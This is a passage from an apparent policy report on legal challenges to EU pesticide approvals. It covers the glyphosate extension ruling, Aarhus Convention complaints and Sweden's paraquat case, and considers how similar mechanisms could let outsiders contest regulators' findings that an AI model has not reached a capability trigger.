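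The court case concerned the 2022 delay. A consortium of producers submitted its renewal dossier in June 2020. Authorities from France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden assessed it together and, according to the European Commission (2023), sent their draft to EFSA and ECHA on 15 June 2021. A public consultation ran from September to November. In March 2022 EFSA asked the producers for more information, which they supplied on time, and in May the two agencies warned the Commission that EFSA's conclusion would be late. According to a timeline from EFSA (2023), the experts' review meeting ended on 2 December 2022, the day the Commission adopted the extension. EFSA delivered its conclusion on 6 July 2023.

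The Commission then had five months before the extended approval expired. That September, Claire Bury, a Commission official, told campaign groups that the timetable was meant to avoid another extension and that a German organisation had requested a review of the previous extension (Bury, 2023). The pending challenge may have added to the pressure to finish, though the Commission had other reasons to want a decision.

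PAN Europe, the European branch of the campaign network Pesticide Action Network, reports that the proposal to renew glyphosate's approval for ten years twice failed to win a qualified majority of member states. In the second vote, the states in favour represented 42% of the EU's population, short of the 65% needed for a qualified majority. There was no qualified majority against renewal either, so EU law let the Commission decide alone.

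### What the scientific bodies concluded and why they differed

In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". It found limited evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in people, chiefly non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in laboratory animals. It also found strong evidence that glyphosate can damage genetic material.

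In 2022, ECHA's risk assessment committee concluded instead that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. This mattered because EU law, with narrow exceptions, forbids the approval of a substance that the EU itself classifies as a known or presumed human carcinogen. IARC's classification does not trigger this ban. The rule resembles a capability trigger, since a stated property leads to a ban, and ECHA's opinion was in effect a finding that glyphosate had not met the trigger.

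EFSA based its own assessment on ECHA's opinion. It identified no critical area of concern, a term it reserves for problems that affect every proposed use of a substance. But it found a high long-term risk to mammals in 12 of the 23 proposed uses, and it could not complete some parts of the assessment, including the dietary risk to consumers.

A common explanation for the disagreement, that IARC assesses hazard and the EU assesses risk, is only partly right. IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while EFSA asks whether it is likely to do harm at the doses people actually encounter. This accounts for some of the difference between IARC and EFSA, but ECHA also classifies hazards and still disagreed with IARC.

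The bodies also used different evidence. IARC relied on publicly available studies and gave weight to research on commercial weedkillers, which contain other chemicals besides glyphosate. The EU agencies also had unpublished studies that the producers had to submit, and these mostly tested glyphosate on its own. Outsiders can check published work, though journals may favour striking results. Industry studies follow standard protocols, but the companies that pay for them have a product to sell.

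Finally, the experts interpreted some of the same animal studies differently. IARC gave more weight to trend tests, which check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. The EU agencies gave more weight to comparisons between each dosed group and the undosed animals, and to whether a result appeared consistently across studies.

PAN Europe's *Next step* objects that the EU assessors chose tests suited to detecting therapeutic effects, which made the tests less able to detect harm. This seems to refer to two-sided tests, which look for a fall in tumours as well as a rise. At the usual 5% significance level, an increase has to reach about 1.96 standard errors in a two-sided test but only about 1.64 in a one-sided test, so an increase between these values would be significant only in the one-sided test.

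The opposing argument is that the tumour findings could be due to chance. Researchers examine many tumour types, in both sexes and at several doses, and a hundred independent tests at the 5% level would produce about five positive results even if glyphosate had no effect. PAN Europe says that the Commission and ECHA relied heavily on an analysis by the consultant Kenny Crump, who regards the findings as false positives. It points out that Crump has defended industries linked to lead, asbestos and benzene. His record is a good reason to check the calculation, but it does not show that the calculation is wrong.

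New evidence has also appeared since the renewal. According to PAN Europe's *Bayer joins EU Commission to defend glyphosate in EU Court*, a study published in 2025 found early leukaemia and other tumours in rats at doses as low as the EU's acceptable daily intake. The Ramazzini Institute, an Italian research centre, had announced leukaemia findings in 2023, before the renewal. This time, critics of the substance had data that the authority could not get. The European Commission wrote at the time that EFSA had already tried several times to obtain data from the project, and that the Commission had told EFSA and ECHA to ask the institute for the full study, including the raw data.

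### Why Aurelia Stiftung won

Aurelia Stiftung, a Berlin non-profit that works mainly to protect bees, argued that the Commission should never have granted the extension of December 2022. The group sent its request on 30 January 2023, exactly eight weeks after the extension appeared in the Official Journal. The Commission refused the request on 3 July, exactly 22 weeks after it was sent. Aurelia then sued in the General Court, where Bayer Agriculture intervened in support of the Commission.

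Bayer raised two objections that would have ended the case before the court considered the extension. One was that Aurelia lacked standing because its main purpose was not environmental. Bayer said that beekeeping was a branch of farming and that honeybees did not live in the wild. The court replied that EU environmental law covers more than the natural environment in the strict sense. Aurelia's articles of association listed the protection of nature and the environment among its aims, and the court had implicitly accepted in Mellifera's case that a bee association could request a review. The Commission had not disputed Aurelia's standing.

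Bayer also objected that Aurelia no longer had any interest in the outcome. The extension had ended in December 2023, the Commission had since renewed the approval, and Aurelia had asked for a review of the renewal as well. The court rejected this objection too, because the Commission had never withdrawn its refusal and there was still a decision to annul. The court also held that a challenger can keep an interest in a case to prevent the same illegality from happening again, provided it could recur outside the particular circumstances of that case. Aurelia's case met this condition because the Commission was likely to interpret the rule on extensions in the same way next time.

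The Commission may extend an approval that is likely to expire before it has decided on renewal, if the delay is "for reasons beyond the control of the applicant". The dispute over the extension was about this condition. Aurelia argued that the applicants, the producers seeking renewal, had caused some of the delay by submitting an incomplete dossier, and cited the large amount of further information that EFSA had requested.

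The Commission argued that the application was complete because the national authorities had accepted it as admissible. It said that requests for more information are a normal part of a renewal, and that the unusual volume of material on glyphosate showed that the producers had been diligent. In its view, gaps in the data might affect the legality of a later renewal, but not that of an extension. It also argued that the law did not require it to work out whether the producers had contributed to a delay that others had caused.

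The court got little help from the rule's wording, which differs between languages. The English version refers to the applicant's "control", the French to its will or intent, and the German to something closer to responsibility. So the court considered the rule's purpose. Lawmakers had put time limits on approvals to keep substances from staying on the market if they might turn out to pose unacceptable risks. They had made extensions depend on the applicant's role because the applicant takes part in every stage of a renewal and can influence how long it takes. Even an applicant that meets every deadline can delay the renewal by supplying poor data.

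The Commission therefore had to examine concretely whether the producers had caused or contributed to the delay. According to the judgment, it had not done so "even in brief". It had pointed to other causes and concluded that the producers were not to blame. On 19 November 2025 the court annulled the Commission's refusal and ordered the Commission to pay Aurelia's costs.

The same day, the court decided two similar cases, about the fungicides boscalid and dimoxystrobin. The Commission had extended the approval of boscalid five times and that of dimoxystrobin six. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Plant protection products* (2025), all three judgments hold that an extension is temporary and exceptional, so the Commission may not grant one automatically or systematically. It must also set the length case by case, to match the time the renewal needs, instead of granting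 a series of short extensions. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court of 19 November 2025* (2026) lists the European Parliament, the Council and the industry association CropLife Europe as interveners for the Commission in the dimoxystrobin case.

Aurelia won on the narrow ground that the Commission had misread the law and so had never asked the right question. The court did not find that glyphosate was dangerous, or even that the producers had caused the delay. After finding the legal error, it did not consider Aurelia's other arguments, including those about the precautionary principle, which calls for protective action while the science is still uncertain. The narrow ground made the case easier to win, because Aurelia did not have to prove that the renewal would have gone faster if the producers had behaved differently.

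### How the Commission responded to the judgment

Once the Commission's refusal was annulled, Aurelia's request was pending again, and six months later the Commission had not answered it. Aurelia Stiftung says in *Glyphosat* (2026) that in May 2026 it formally called on the Commission to act. In July the Commission replied that the later ten-year approval had made a review of the one-year extension unnecessary. On 16 September Aurelia returned to the General Court with an action for failure to act, which asks the court to declare an institution's inaction unlawful.

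The Commission's position makes some practical sense, since reconsidering an extension that ended in 2023 would not change what anyone may spray today. Aurelia answers that the extension was the legal basis for using glyphosate for a whole year, and that a later approval cannot fix it retroactively. The 2025 judgment partly supports Aurelia, because the court rejected Bayer's argument that the renewal left the group with nothing to gain. Still, an interest in a lawsuit is not quite the same as a right to a new reply, and the Commission may say that its July letter was the reply.

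A ruling of 25 November 2026 suggests that the General Court is willing to find a failure to act when the Commission lets a public commitment lapse. In response to a petition against caged farming with about 1.4 million signatures, the Commission had promised a legislative proposal by the end of 2023, but it did not make one. The court held that the Commission had a continuing duty to publish a new timetable as long as it still intended to act (Court of Justice of the European Union, *European citizens’ initiative ‘End the Cage Age’*, 2026). The comparison with Aurelia is loose, because that duty came from the regulation on citizens' initiatives, while Aurelia has to rely on the general obligation to comply with judgments. The petition's organisers had asked for the new timetable in November 2023, three years before the ruling.

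The November 2025 judgments may matter more for other substances. In September 2026 the General Court heard a case brought by the German group Deutsche Umwelthilfe about repeated extensions for the weedkiller S-metolachlor. But the rules may change before the courts have finished applying them. Moreau (2026) reports in *«La parole des scientifiques est bafouée»* that on 30 September member states agreed on a reform that would prolong the approvals of many pesticides by several years. If it becomes law, the Commission may have less need to extend approvals one at a time, and groups would have fewer extensions to contest.

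### The challenges to the 2023 renewal

The extension case concerned a single year, while the larger cases challenge the renewal itself and the science behind it. Several groups asked the Commission to review the renewal in January 2024, but it rejected their requests. Three French organisations sued at the beginning of August: the research group Criigen, an association of mayors opposed to pesticides, and Agir pour l'Environnement (Servia, *MEP Christophe Clergeau supports new legal challenge by three associations*). PAN Europe and five partner organisations followed on 12 December 2024 (Agence Europe, *Opposed to re-approval of glyphosate, PAN Europe is bringing case*, 2024). Aurelia says it has also sued over the renewal.

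PAN Europe argues that the Commission approved glyphosate on the basis of an assessment that did not meet the law's requirements. It says the agencies never properly evaluated the long-term toxicity of a complete weedkiller, as opposed to glyphosate alone, and set aside published research in favour of industry studies. It also objects that they did not assess effects on biodiversity and gut bacteria because there was no official guidance for doing so. In its earlier request for review, PAN Europe alleged that the producers had left out a 2001 study of a glyphosate salt, in which the offspring of exposed animals developed adverse effects. If so, the omission resembles an AI developer withholding a bad test result from the authority.

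PAN Europe's lawyer, Antoine Bailleux, accepts that the Commission has some leeway in managing risks, but argues that it has this leeway only if the risk assessment is excellent, transparent and independent. Much of the outcome will depend on how far the court accepts that argument. Judges can check whether the Commission asked the right legal question, as they did for Aurelia, far more confidently than they can choose between two interpretations of a rat study.

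Bayer is again taking part on the Commission's side. PAN Europe treats this as a sign that the renewal serves corporate interests, but it would be odd to rule on a company's product without hearing from the company. Supporters of the challenge can also ask to intervene. The consumer group foodwatch (2025) reports that it and associations of people harmed by pesticides asked to join PAN Europe's case.

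The General Court heard the French groups' case in spring 2026. Agir pour l'Environnement, a claimant and so not a neutral source, reported in *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026) that the hearing took six hours and that the Commission's representatives, with Bayer's lawyer beside them, struggled to defend the renewal. On 30 October, 26 months after filing, the group was still waiting for a decision. No judgment had been reported by early December, three years after the renewal.

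Aurelia's ruling took nearly as long. It came 35 months after the extension it concerned and more than 28 months after the Commission's refusal. Challenges unrelated to glyphosate can be slow too. On 2 September 2026 the General Court rejected a challenge by two climate groups to the emission limits that the Commission had set for member states, according to Reuters' *EU court rejects NGO challenge to bloc’s 2023 to 2030 emissions allocations* (2026). The Commission had adopted those limits in June 2023, more than three years before the ruling.

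### What carries over to an AI finding

The Aarhus Regulation would not help most groups that want to contest a decision about AI. A group can use it only if its primary aim is environmental and it accuses the Commission of breaking environmental law. The AI Act mentions environmental protection among its purposes, and the courts interpret "environmental law" broadly, so a group may try to argue that the Act qualifies. But a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities would not meet the first condition. Lawmakers would have to pass new legislation to give it a comparable right.

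Rules for AI could copy the regulation's approach to standing, which depends on what kind of organisation the challenger is, not on whether the decision harms it more than anyone else. This suits AI well because a model that can attack computer networks endangers people who can't know in advance that they are at risk. A requirement that the group has existed for two years might need some thought, since many organisations with expertise in testing frontier models are young.

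The duty to reply would also help challengers. METR could criticise Anthropic's August finding but could not require an answer. Under internal review, the authority has to give its reasons in writing, and a court can annul them if they rest on a mistake of law. Aurelia's case suggests how this could work for a capability trigger. Suppose an authority clears a model because its tests were inconclusive, and the developer had given the testers little time or a restricted version. A court following the same reasoning would ask whether the authority had examined the developer's part in making the tests inconclusive. The challenger would not have to show what better tests would have found.

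The ruling on continuing interest may be even more useful. AI developers replace their models every few months, so by the time a court reaches a disputed finding, the developer can nearly always say the model is obsolete. If that argument succeeded, courts would hardly ever rule on these findings. A similar argument failed in Aurelia's case because the authority was likely to repeat its error, and an authority that misreads a trigger for one AI model will probably misread it for the next.

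The timetable is much harder to transfer to AI. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had not met its threshold for accelerated AI research, then announced in November that it had. Under the EU's rules, a group that requested a review in August might still have been waiting for the Commission's first reply. METR's investigation took eleven weeks, half the time the Commission may take to answer. A pesticide case can still be worth winning after three years because farmers spray every season, so a late judgment can prevent later harm. A training run may finish within months, after which a ruling can no longer prevent it.

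A pesticide approval also expires. A producer that wants to keep it must apply for renewal at least three years before the end date and supply up-to-date evidence, whether or not anyone has complained. Even a group that loses every case over the 2023 renewal can therefore expect a new assessment of glyphosate, unless the rules change. A finding that an AI capability trigger was not met gets a comparable reassessment only if the trigger's drafters provide for one. Yet such a finding may go out of date much faster than one about a chemical, whose properties do not change, because better tools and prompting can bring out abilities in an AI model that the original tests missed.

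A drafter could make each not-met finding lapse after, say, six months, so that the developer has to submit the model for new tests. The history of glyphosate suggests that the rule would also need to limit extensions, because an understaffed authority will be tempted to extend the old finding while it works on the new one, as the Commission repeatedly did with glyphosate's approval. The limit should resemble the one the General Court enforced in 2025, so that a developer could not keep its clearance if it had caused or contributed to the delay.

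## Complaints to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee

Aurelia Stiftung could challenge the glyphosate extension only because the EU had widened its internal review procedure in 2021. That reform began with a 2008 complaint by ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee. The committee's nine unpaid members examine whether governments give the public the rights set out in the convention, including the right to challenge approvals. The committee cannot overturn an approval.

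### The three rights and who can complain

The Aarhus Convention has 48 parties, including the EU and all its member states. It gives the public a right to obtain environmental information without explaining why they want it. Authorities may refuse requests only on certain grounds, such as public security or commercial confidentiality. The convention also gives the public a right to take part in decisions on projects like power plants while all options are still open.

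The third right is access to justice. Under Article 9(3), people who meet whatever criteria national law sets must be able to challenge acts and omissions by public authorities or private parties that break environmental law. Article 9(4) requires these procedures to be fair, timely and not prohibitively expensive, and to provide adequate and effective remedies.

In 2002 the Aarhus parties let "one or more members of the public" complain about any party, whereas many treaties leave complaints to governments. The rules are in *Decision I/7 Review of Compliance* (2004), published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the convention. The committee can reject a complaint for being anonymous, abusive, manifestly unreasonable, or incompatible with the decision or the convention, but not because the complainant has suffered no harm.

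The public has used this right far more than governments have used theirs. *Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*, a presentation by Clément, the committee's vice-chair, reports that the committee had received 210 complaints from the public and three submissions from parties by 17 October 2024.

### Who sits on the committee

Governments and environmental groups can nominate candidates for the Committee, and the Meeting of the Parties elects the members by consensus or, if that fails, by secret ballot. The meeting brings together all the governments in the convention, normally every four years. Candidates need a good reputation and recognised competence in the field, and no two members may be nationals of the same state. Members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their countries.

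The committee has long taken this to exclude serving government officials. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg, two legal academics who wrote about the November 2025 meeting, recall that one member resigned after taking a permanent government post. At that meeting, the European Commission nominated an official from its Legal Service, arguing that its role as guardian of EU law made it different from a national government. But EU staff rules require officials to act solely in the Union's interests, and the committee regularly hears complaints against the EU.

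*Near rebellions and underhand tactics at Aarhus Convention* (Langrand, 2025) reports that the committee's chair, Áine Ryall, threatened to resign if the meeting elected a particular candidate. Norway and Switzerland also objected to him, and the Commission accepted a compromise candidate.

### From a complaint to an endorsed finding

A complainant writes to the convention's secretariat and encloses supporting evidence. Landmark Chambers (2013), a group of London barristers, advised complainants to leave out anything that does not help establish the breach, and to add a three-page summary if the case is complicated. Complainants who fear persecution can ask the committee to keep their identity secret, even from the government they are complaining about.

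The committee first decides, on a preliminary basis, whether the complaint is admissible. It should take account of any available domestic remedy, unless that remedy would take unreasonably long or would obviously not work. This is more lenient than the European Court of Human Rights, which normally turns away applicants who have not exhausted the national courts. Complainants to the Aarhus committee still need to explain whether they tried those courts and, if not, why.

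If the complaint goes ahead, the government has up to five months to reply in writing. The committee can request more information, consult experts and hold a hearing, but it can gather information inside a country only with that government's consent. Both sides can take part in the discussion of the case. The committee then drafts its findings in private, sends the draft to both sides for comment, and adopts a final version.

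When the committee finds non-compliance, it usually makes recommendations. If the government accepts them, the committee can issue them immediately. Otherwise they go to the next Meeting of the Parties, which can endorse the findings, ask the government for a plan with a timetable, issue a formal caution, or suspend the party's special rights and privileges under the convention.

Lawyers disagree about the effect of endorsement. Schneider and Andrusevych (2026), in *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025*, write that endorsed findings have an "undisputed legally binding character". Barritt and Leino-Sandberg say findings are not directly binding, but endorsement turns them into an agreed interpretation of the treaty. The European Commission has described endorsed findings as binding on the parties, according to *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations*,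 an academic article on how the EU has responded to the committee. Governments care enough about endorsement to dispute it.

### ClientEarth's complaint against the EU

ClientEarth's complaint, ACCC/C/2008/32, was about who could challenge EU decisions. Almost no environmental groups had standing under the EU courts' Plaumann test, and internal review did not yet cover general measures.

In its first findings, issued in 2011, the committee said that the EU would be in breach of the convention if its courts kept to their strict approach, unless internal review made up for it. The committee then waited until January 2015 for the EU courts to finish a case about the scope of internal review.

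In 2016, the committee sent out draft findings against the EU. ClientEarth expected the final version that September, but the Commission asked for another hearing, and the committee did not adopt the findings until 17 March 2017. It concluded that the EU was in breach of Articles 9(3) and 9(4), because the EU's courts were too hard to access and, according to ClientEarth's *Compliance Committee of the Aarhus Convention rules EU in breach* (2017), internal review did not compensate for this.

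The Meeting of the Parties was due to consider the findings in September 2017. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, wanted the meeting to "take note of" the findings instead of endorsing them. It also wanted to remove every reference to the Court of Justice from the recommendations, arguing that the EU's political institutions cannot give instructions to its judges.

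They can't, but a state is responsible under international law for what its courts do, as the committee held in a later case against the United Kingdom. The EU's lawmakers could also open another route without instructing the judges, and eventually did.

The other parties would not agree merely to take note of the findings, so the meeting put off its decision until 2021. It could in theory have voted, because a decision can pass with a three-quarters majority if consensus fails. If all 48 votes were cast, 36 would be enough to pass a decision and 13 to block it. The EU and its member states have 27 votes, so they could easily block a decision but could not pass one by themselves.

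In June 2018, the Council asked the Commission to study how the EU could comply. The Commission published its study in October 2019 and proposed a new law a year later. The committee gave advice on the proposal, and the EU changed the final text to address some of the committee's criticisms. The Meeting of the Parties endorsed the 2017 findings in October 2021, after the EU had changed its law.

The amendment opened internal review to general measures, which is why Aurelia could contest an extension of glyphosate's approval and Mellifera could not. Pressure for reform came from campaigners and politicians inside the EU as well as from the committee, but the amendment addressed the gap that the committee had identified. Groups with no connection to ClientEarth have since used it.

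The committee had much less influence on the EU courts, which still apply the Plaumann test. *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* concludes that the committee's findings had very little effect, if any, on that test. Change also came slowly, and the Commission prolonged glyphosate's approval four times between ClientEarth's complaint and the amendment.

### How many complaints succeed and how long they take

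About 35% of the public's complaints have been inadmissible or ended without findings, according to Landmark Chambers' mid-2026 blog post *A cornucopia of Aarhus news*. Many of the other 65% are still pending. Bechtel (2025), in *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties*, counted more than 90 findings on complaints from the public by March 2025, including cases in which the committee found no breach.

Roughly a fifth of the 210 complaints received by October 2024 may still have been open. About 90 led to findings, and if 35% ended without findings, that accounts for about 74 more, which leaves about 46. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different dates.

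Bechtel, a lawyer at ClientEarth, calls the committee arguably the most effective compliance mechanism of any international environmental agreement. ClientEarth has an interest in saying so, but Bechtel can point to changes in national law as well as EU law. The committee's findings helped environmental groups challenge German authorities, improved public participation in Czech environmental assessments, and led the UK to limit the costs that claimants risk in environmental cases.

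The same article reports that in March 2025 the committee was resolving complaints from 2015 to 2017, so those complainants had waited roughly eight to ten years. Some cases are quicker. That month, the committee also adopted findings on a 2020 complaint about a Spanish nuclear plant, but even four or five years is a long time for a procedure that enforces a right to timely justice.

The main cause seems to be a lack of staff. The members do the work in their spare time, with the help of two full-time employees. The number of complaints has grown as more people have learned about the procedure, but its resources have not grown as quickly.

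A party can add to the delay by resisting endorsement. In 2015, two environmental groups complained that the public could not challenge the European Commission's decisions on state aid (government subsidies to companies). The committee found a breach in March 2021. The EU again persuaded the Meeting of the Parties to postpone its decision on whether to endorse the finding, and the EU changed its rules in 2025. In November 2025, ten years after the complaint, the meeting endorsed the finding.

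### The November 2025 meeting

The parties met in Geneva from 17 to 20 November 2025 and argued over whether they had had enough time to read the committee's findings, some of which it had adopted only weeks earlier. The EU and its member states proposed postponing the most recent findings, saying these were too long and complex to assess properly. According to the Council of the EU's *Draft position paper of the EU and its Member States*, prepared before the meeting, the EU considered accepting only findings at least nine or twelve months old. This would have delayed all or part of the decisions on eight countries.

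Ryall told the governments that the committee had kept to their rules "at enormous cost". Eleanor Sharpston, a committee member and former adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, said the governments could change the rules for the future but should not apply the change retrospectively. The governments had a reasonable point about timing, because a few weeks is not long to consider an interpretation that will apply to every party. But they had worked to the same timetable at six previous meetings and objected just as unwelcome findings arrived, so it is hard to tell whether they were objecting to the timetable or to the findings.

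The EU gave way, and the meeting postponed only the decision on the United Kingdom. That decision included a finding on a complaint by the campaign group Friends of the Earth. In October 2025, the committee found that the UK had breached the convention in 2017 by drafting the EU Withdrawal Bill, the main law preparing for Brexit, without giving the public a chance to comment. Friends of the Earth's *UN committee finds UK breached Aarhus rights* (2025) notes that the UK still had no consistent way of consulting the public on draft laws that might significantly affect the environment.

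In April 2026, the committee asked the UK for a plan to correct this. The UK refused, arguing that it would be inappropriate to carry out recommendations that the Meeting of the Parties had not endorsed. A government that opposed endorsement can therefore use the lack of endorsement as a reason to do nothing. The Meeting's next ordinary session is in 2029.

The parties also left the convention's funding voluntary. The Council of the EU's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025) records that only about $20,000 was available for 2026. The committee has since held some meetings online and considered quicker ways to reject inadmissible complaints.

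The governments agreed to discuss the complaints procedure before their next meeting. In June 2026, the EU supported the UK in keeping open the option to revise Decision I/7, according to the Council of the EU's *Thirtieth meeting of the Working Group of the Parties* (2026). A revision could make the procedure faster, but it could also restrict the public's right to complain, which comes from the same decision.

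### What the committee cannot do

The Spanish nuclear case shows how narrow a finding can be. In July 2020, Spain extended the operation of two reactors at Almaraz until 2027 and 2028. The committee found that Spain should first have given people in Spain and Portugal a chance to take part in the decision. It did not assess whether the reactors were safe to run, and its finding did not cancel or suspend the extension. More than half of the first reactor's extension had passed by the time the committee adopted the finding.

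Unlike a reverse appeal, a complaint to the committee alleges that a government failed to provide a procedure the convention requires. The committee can uphold the complaint without deciding whether the government's approval was right, so it does not repeat scientific tests or choose between rival assessments of a danger.

The committee can still influence how national courts handle scientific disputes. In Bulgaria, the authorities can let a project begin while a challenge to it is pending. The committee found that when challengers asked courts to prevent this, the courts relied on the conclusions of the environmental assessment under challenge. Under the draft decision for the 2025 meeting, Bulgaria would have to make sure that its courts assess the risk of damage themselves, considering all the significant facts and arguments.

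The committee has no way to make Bulgaria do this. The Meeting of the Parties gave Bulgaria a formal caution in 2017 for restricting who could challenge planning and construction decisions. Eight years later, Bulgaria still maintained that the convention did not require it to change those rules. The draft decision kept the caution in place and threatened a second one over other failures. Stronger pressure may drive a government out of the convention. When Belarus opposed the decision against it in 2021, the other parties put the decision to a vote, and Belarus withdrew the following year.

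### A similar committee for AI findings

People have no treaty rights over AI decisions comparable to those in the Aarhus Convention, so a similar committee for AI would need a new treaty. It would probably be most useful for examining who can challenge a finding that a model has not reached a capability trigger. The Aarhus committee allows countries to limit who can sue, but not so strictly that they shut out all or almost all environmental organisations. If an AI treaty adopted that standard, a country that let developers appeal halts but let no outside group contest a finding that a trigger was not reached would probably be in breach. The committee could determine this without testing a model or seeing any confidential results.

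The committee could also hear complaints from abroad. The Almaraz finding recognised the right of people in Portugal to take part in a Spanish decision. Someone in Barbados might similarly complain that another country did not let foreigners comment or object before it cleared a model capable of attacking Barbadian banks. The rule allowing complainants' identities to be kept secret would help employees of AI companies, although a company might still guess who had complained if only a few people knew the details.

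But such a committee could not decide whether a model had reached a trigger, order new tests or pause a training run. It could at most find that a country's courts relied too heavily on a developer's disputed evaluation, as the Aarhus committee found Bulgaria's courts had done with environmental assessments. It also could not review companies' voluntary policies unless the treaty required governments to regulate them. METR's dispute with Anthropic, for example, concerned a finding the company made under its own policy. And the committee could examine only countries that had joined the treaty. The United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, has never joined the Aarhus Convention.

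Delay would be a serious problem. Anthropic published the first version of its scaling policy in September 2023. If someone had complained the same day about a finding under that policy, and the complaint had taken as long as the one about the EU Withdrawal Bill, the answer would arrive in 2031, when nobody would be using the model. A complaint about the law itself would stay useful for longer, because a rule that stops outsiders from contesting one clearance will also stop them from contesting the next. Groups would therefore do best to complain about bad rules early, before a particular model worries them.

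The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid some of the delays by letting findings take effect automatically unless a large majority of governments, excluding the one concerned, voted to reject them. That would prevent a government from blocking a finding against itself and then citing the lack of endorsement, as the UK did in 2026. The drafters could also set a deadline for findings and require governments to pay fixed contributions, since a committee with two staff and $20,000 would struggle to meet a deadline.

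## Challenges brought by states

Under most treaties, only governments can bring a dispute. A campaign group that believed a treaty body had cleared a dangerous AI model would usually have to persuade a state to take up the case. States also have resources that few groups can match, such as intelligence services, money for lawyers and, in some countries, public laboratories that test AI models. But they are often reluctant to bring complaints. Governments have hardly ever used their right to complain to the Aarhus committee, for example. A government that accuses another may damage trade or an alliance, and may invite scrutiny of its own record.

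### When a state has standing

EU member states have the easiest route. The EU treaties let any of them ask the EU courts to annul a binding decision of the European Commission, and the deadline is usually about two months. A member state does not have to show that the decision affects it, so the Plaumann test, which keeps out most private challengers, does not apply. This privilege belongs to national governments, so Belgium could have sued over the 2017 renewal of glyphosate's approval even though the Brussels region could not.

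Member states would have the same privilege in challenging decisions under the EU AI Act. If the Commission accepted a developer's argument that its model was an exception to the presumption of systemic risk, any member state could contest that decision in court, while a consumer group would have almost no way to do so. The state would still have to show that the Commission had taken a decision with legal effects. If the Commission had never considered a model below the act's computing threshold, there might be nothing to annul, because the act does not require the Commission to designate such models.

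Outside the EU, the main court for disputes between states is the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague. States have traditionally gone there over injuries to themselves or their citizens. For some treaties, however, the court now lets any state that has joined the treaty sue another for breaching it, even if the breach did not harm the suing state.

The leading case concerned Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad who was living in Senegal. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 20 July 2012* (2012), Belgium sued in 2009 to make Senegal either prosecute him for crimes including torture or extradite him. In *Belgium v Senegal*, the ICJ held that Belgium could demand an end to the alleged breach simply because both countries had joined the UN Convention against Torture. It saw no need to decide whether Belgium had a special interest. Lawyers call such obligations,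 which each party owes to all the others, *erga omnes partes*.

The Gambia relied on the same principle in 2019, when it accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya. Myanmar objected that The Gambia, a small West African country, was not specially affected, whereas Myanmar's neighbour Bangladesh had taken in hundreds of thousands of refugees. The court rejected the objection in 2022 by fifteen votes to one. Bangladesh could not easily have sued instead, because it had opted out of the part of the Genocide Convention that gives the court jurisdiction. Longobardo observes in *The Standing of Indirectly Injured States in the Litigation of Community Interests* that, since the Belgian case, the court has not hesitated to recognise the standing of indirectly injured states.

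A treaty that required governments to halt models above a capability trigger would probably create obligations owed to every party, since a model that can attack foreign networks endangers them all. Barbados, for example, could then challenge a finding that the trigger was not met before anyone had hacked one of its banks.

Even with standing, Barbados could bring a case to the ICJ only if both it and the state it sued had accepted the court's jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China accepts it in general, so the AI treaty would need a clause giving the court jurisdiction and would have to stop parties from opting out of that clause. Only states can be parties to ICJ cases, so Barbados also could not sue an international authority that had wrongly cleared a model. It would have to sue the country hosting the model and argue that this country had broken a duty of its own. Drafters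 could avoid this problem by letting states appeal the authority's decisions to the ICJ. The Chicago Convention on civil aviation similarly lets states appeal to the court when the council of the UN's aviation agency decides a dispute between them.

### How Sweden overturned the approval of paraquat

Sweden's case against the weedkiller paraquat is probably the closest a state has come to winning a reverse appeal on the science. Sweden banned paraquat in 1983, according to *Sweden*, a news item from ETUI-REHS, the research institute of Europe's trade unions. Producers applied for EU approval in 1993, and the Commission granted it on 1 December 2003. *Court of First Instance Quashes Commission Directive on Paraquat* (2007), a briefing from the environmental policy institute IEEP, notes that Sweden, Denmark, Austria and Finland had voted against approval in committee. Sweden sued in February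 2004, and the other three countries joined on its side.

On 11 July 2007 the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, annulled the approval. A press release from the Court of First Instance (2007) describes several faults in the Commission's assessment:

- Studies had examined a possible link between paraquat and Parkinson's disease, but the producers never mentioned the issue and the Commission's reports did not assess this research. The Commission had nevertheless concluded that there was no sign of harm to the nervous system.
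- In a Guatemalan study, one worker who used paraquat under the proposed conditions had an exposure of 118% of the permitted level.
- A French study advised against spraying paraquat from a knapsack. The study had played an important part in the Commission's decision, but had not gone through the required assessment.
- The producers proposed 14 types of use. The Commission had considered the danger to hares in only one of them and the danger to birds' embryos in only one other, and gave no reason for leaving out the remaining 12.

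In its challenge to the approval of paraquat, Sweden did not have to prove that the substance causes Parkinson's disease. The judgment, quoted in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* (Leonelli, 2021), held that solid evidence that "may reasonably raise doubts as to the safety of a substance" is in principle enough to rule out approval, even if the science remains uncertain.

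Sweden gained more from this judgment than Aurelia Stiftung did from the 2025 glyphosate judgment, which annulled only a refusal of internal review. Sweden could challenge the approval itself, so its win removed paraquat from the EU's list of permitted substances. Agence Europe's *Court of First Instance annuls Commission's authorisation of use of paraquat* (2007) reported that the Commission could either reassess the chemical properly or appeal. The Commission did not appeal, and the EU has not approved paraquat since.

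Other challengers are unlikely to win as easily. Leonelli, a legal academic, calls this the only successful action in which a challenger used the precautionary principle to attack an EU measure as too weak. She concludes that the risks and the scientific uncertainty must be very high before the court will intervene. The pesticide rules also helped the challenger by setting a numerical limit on workers' exposure, because judges can tell that 118% of the limit is too much without choosing between rival scientists. A capability trigger with a measurable definition would give a challenger the same advantage, while one that depends on whether a model gives an attacker "significant" help would leave much more to the authority's judgement.

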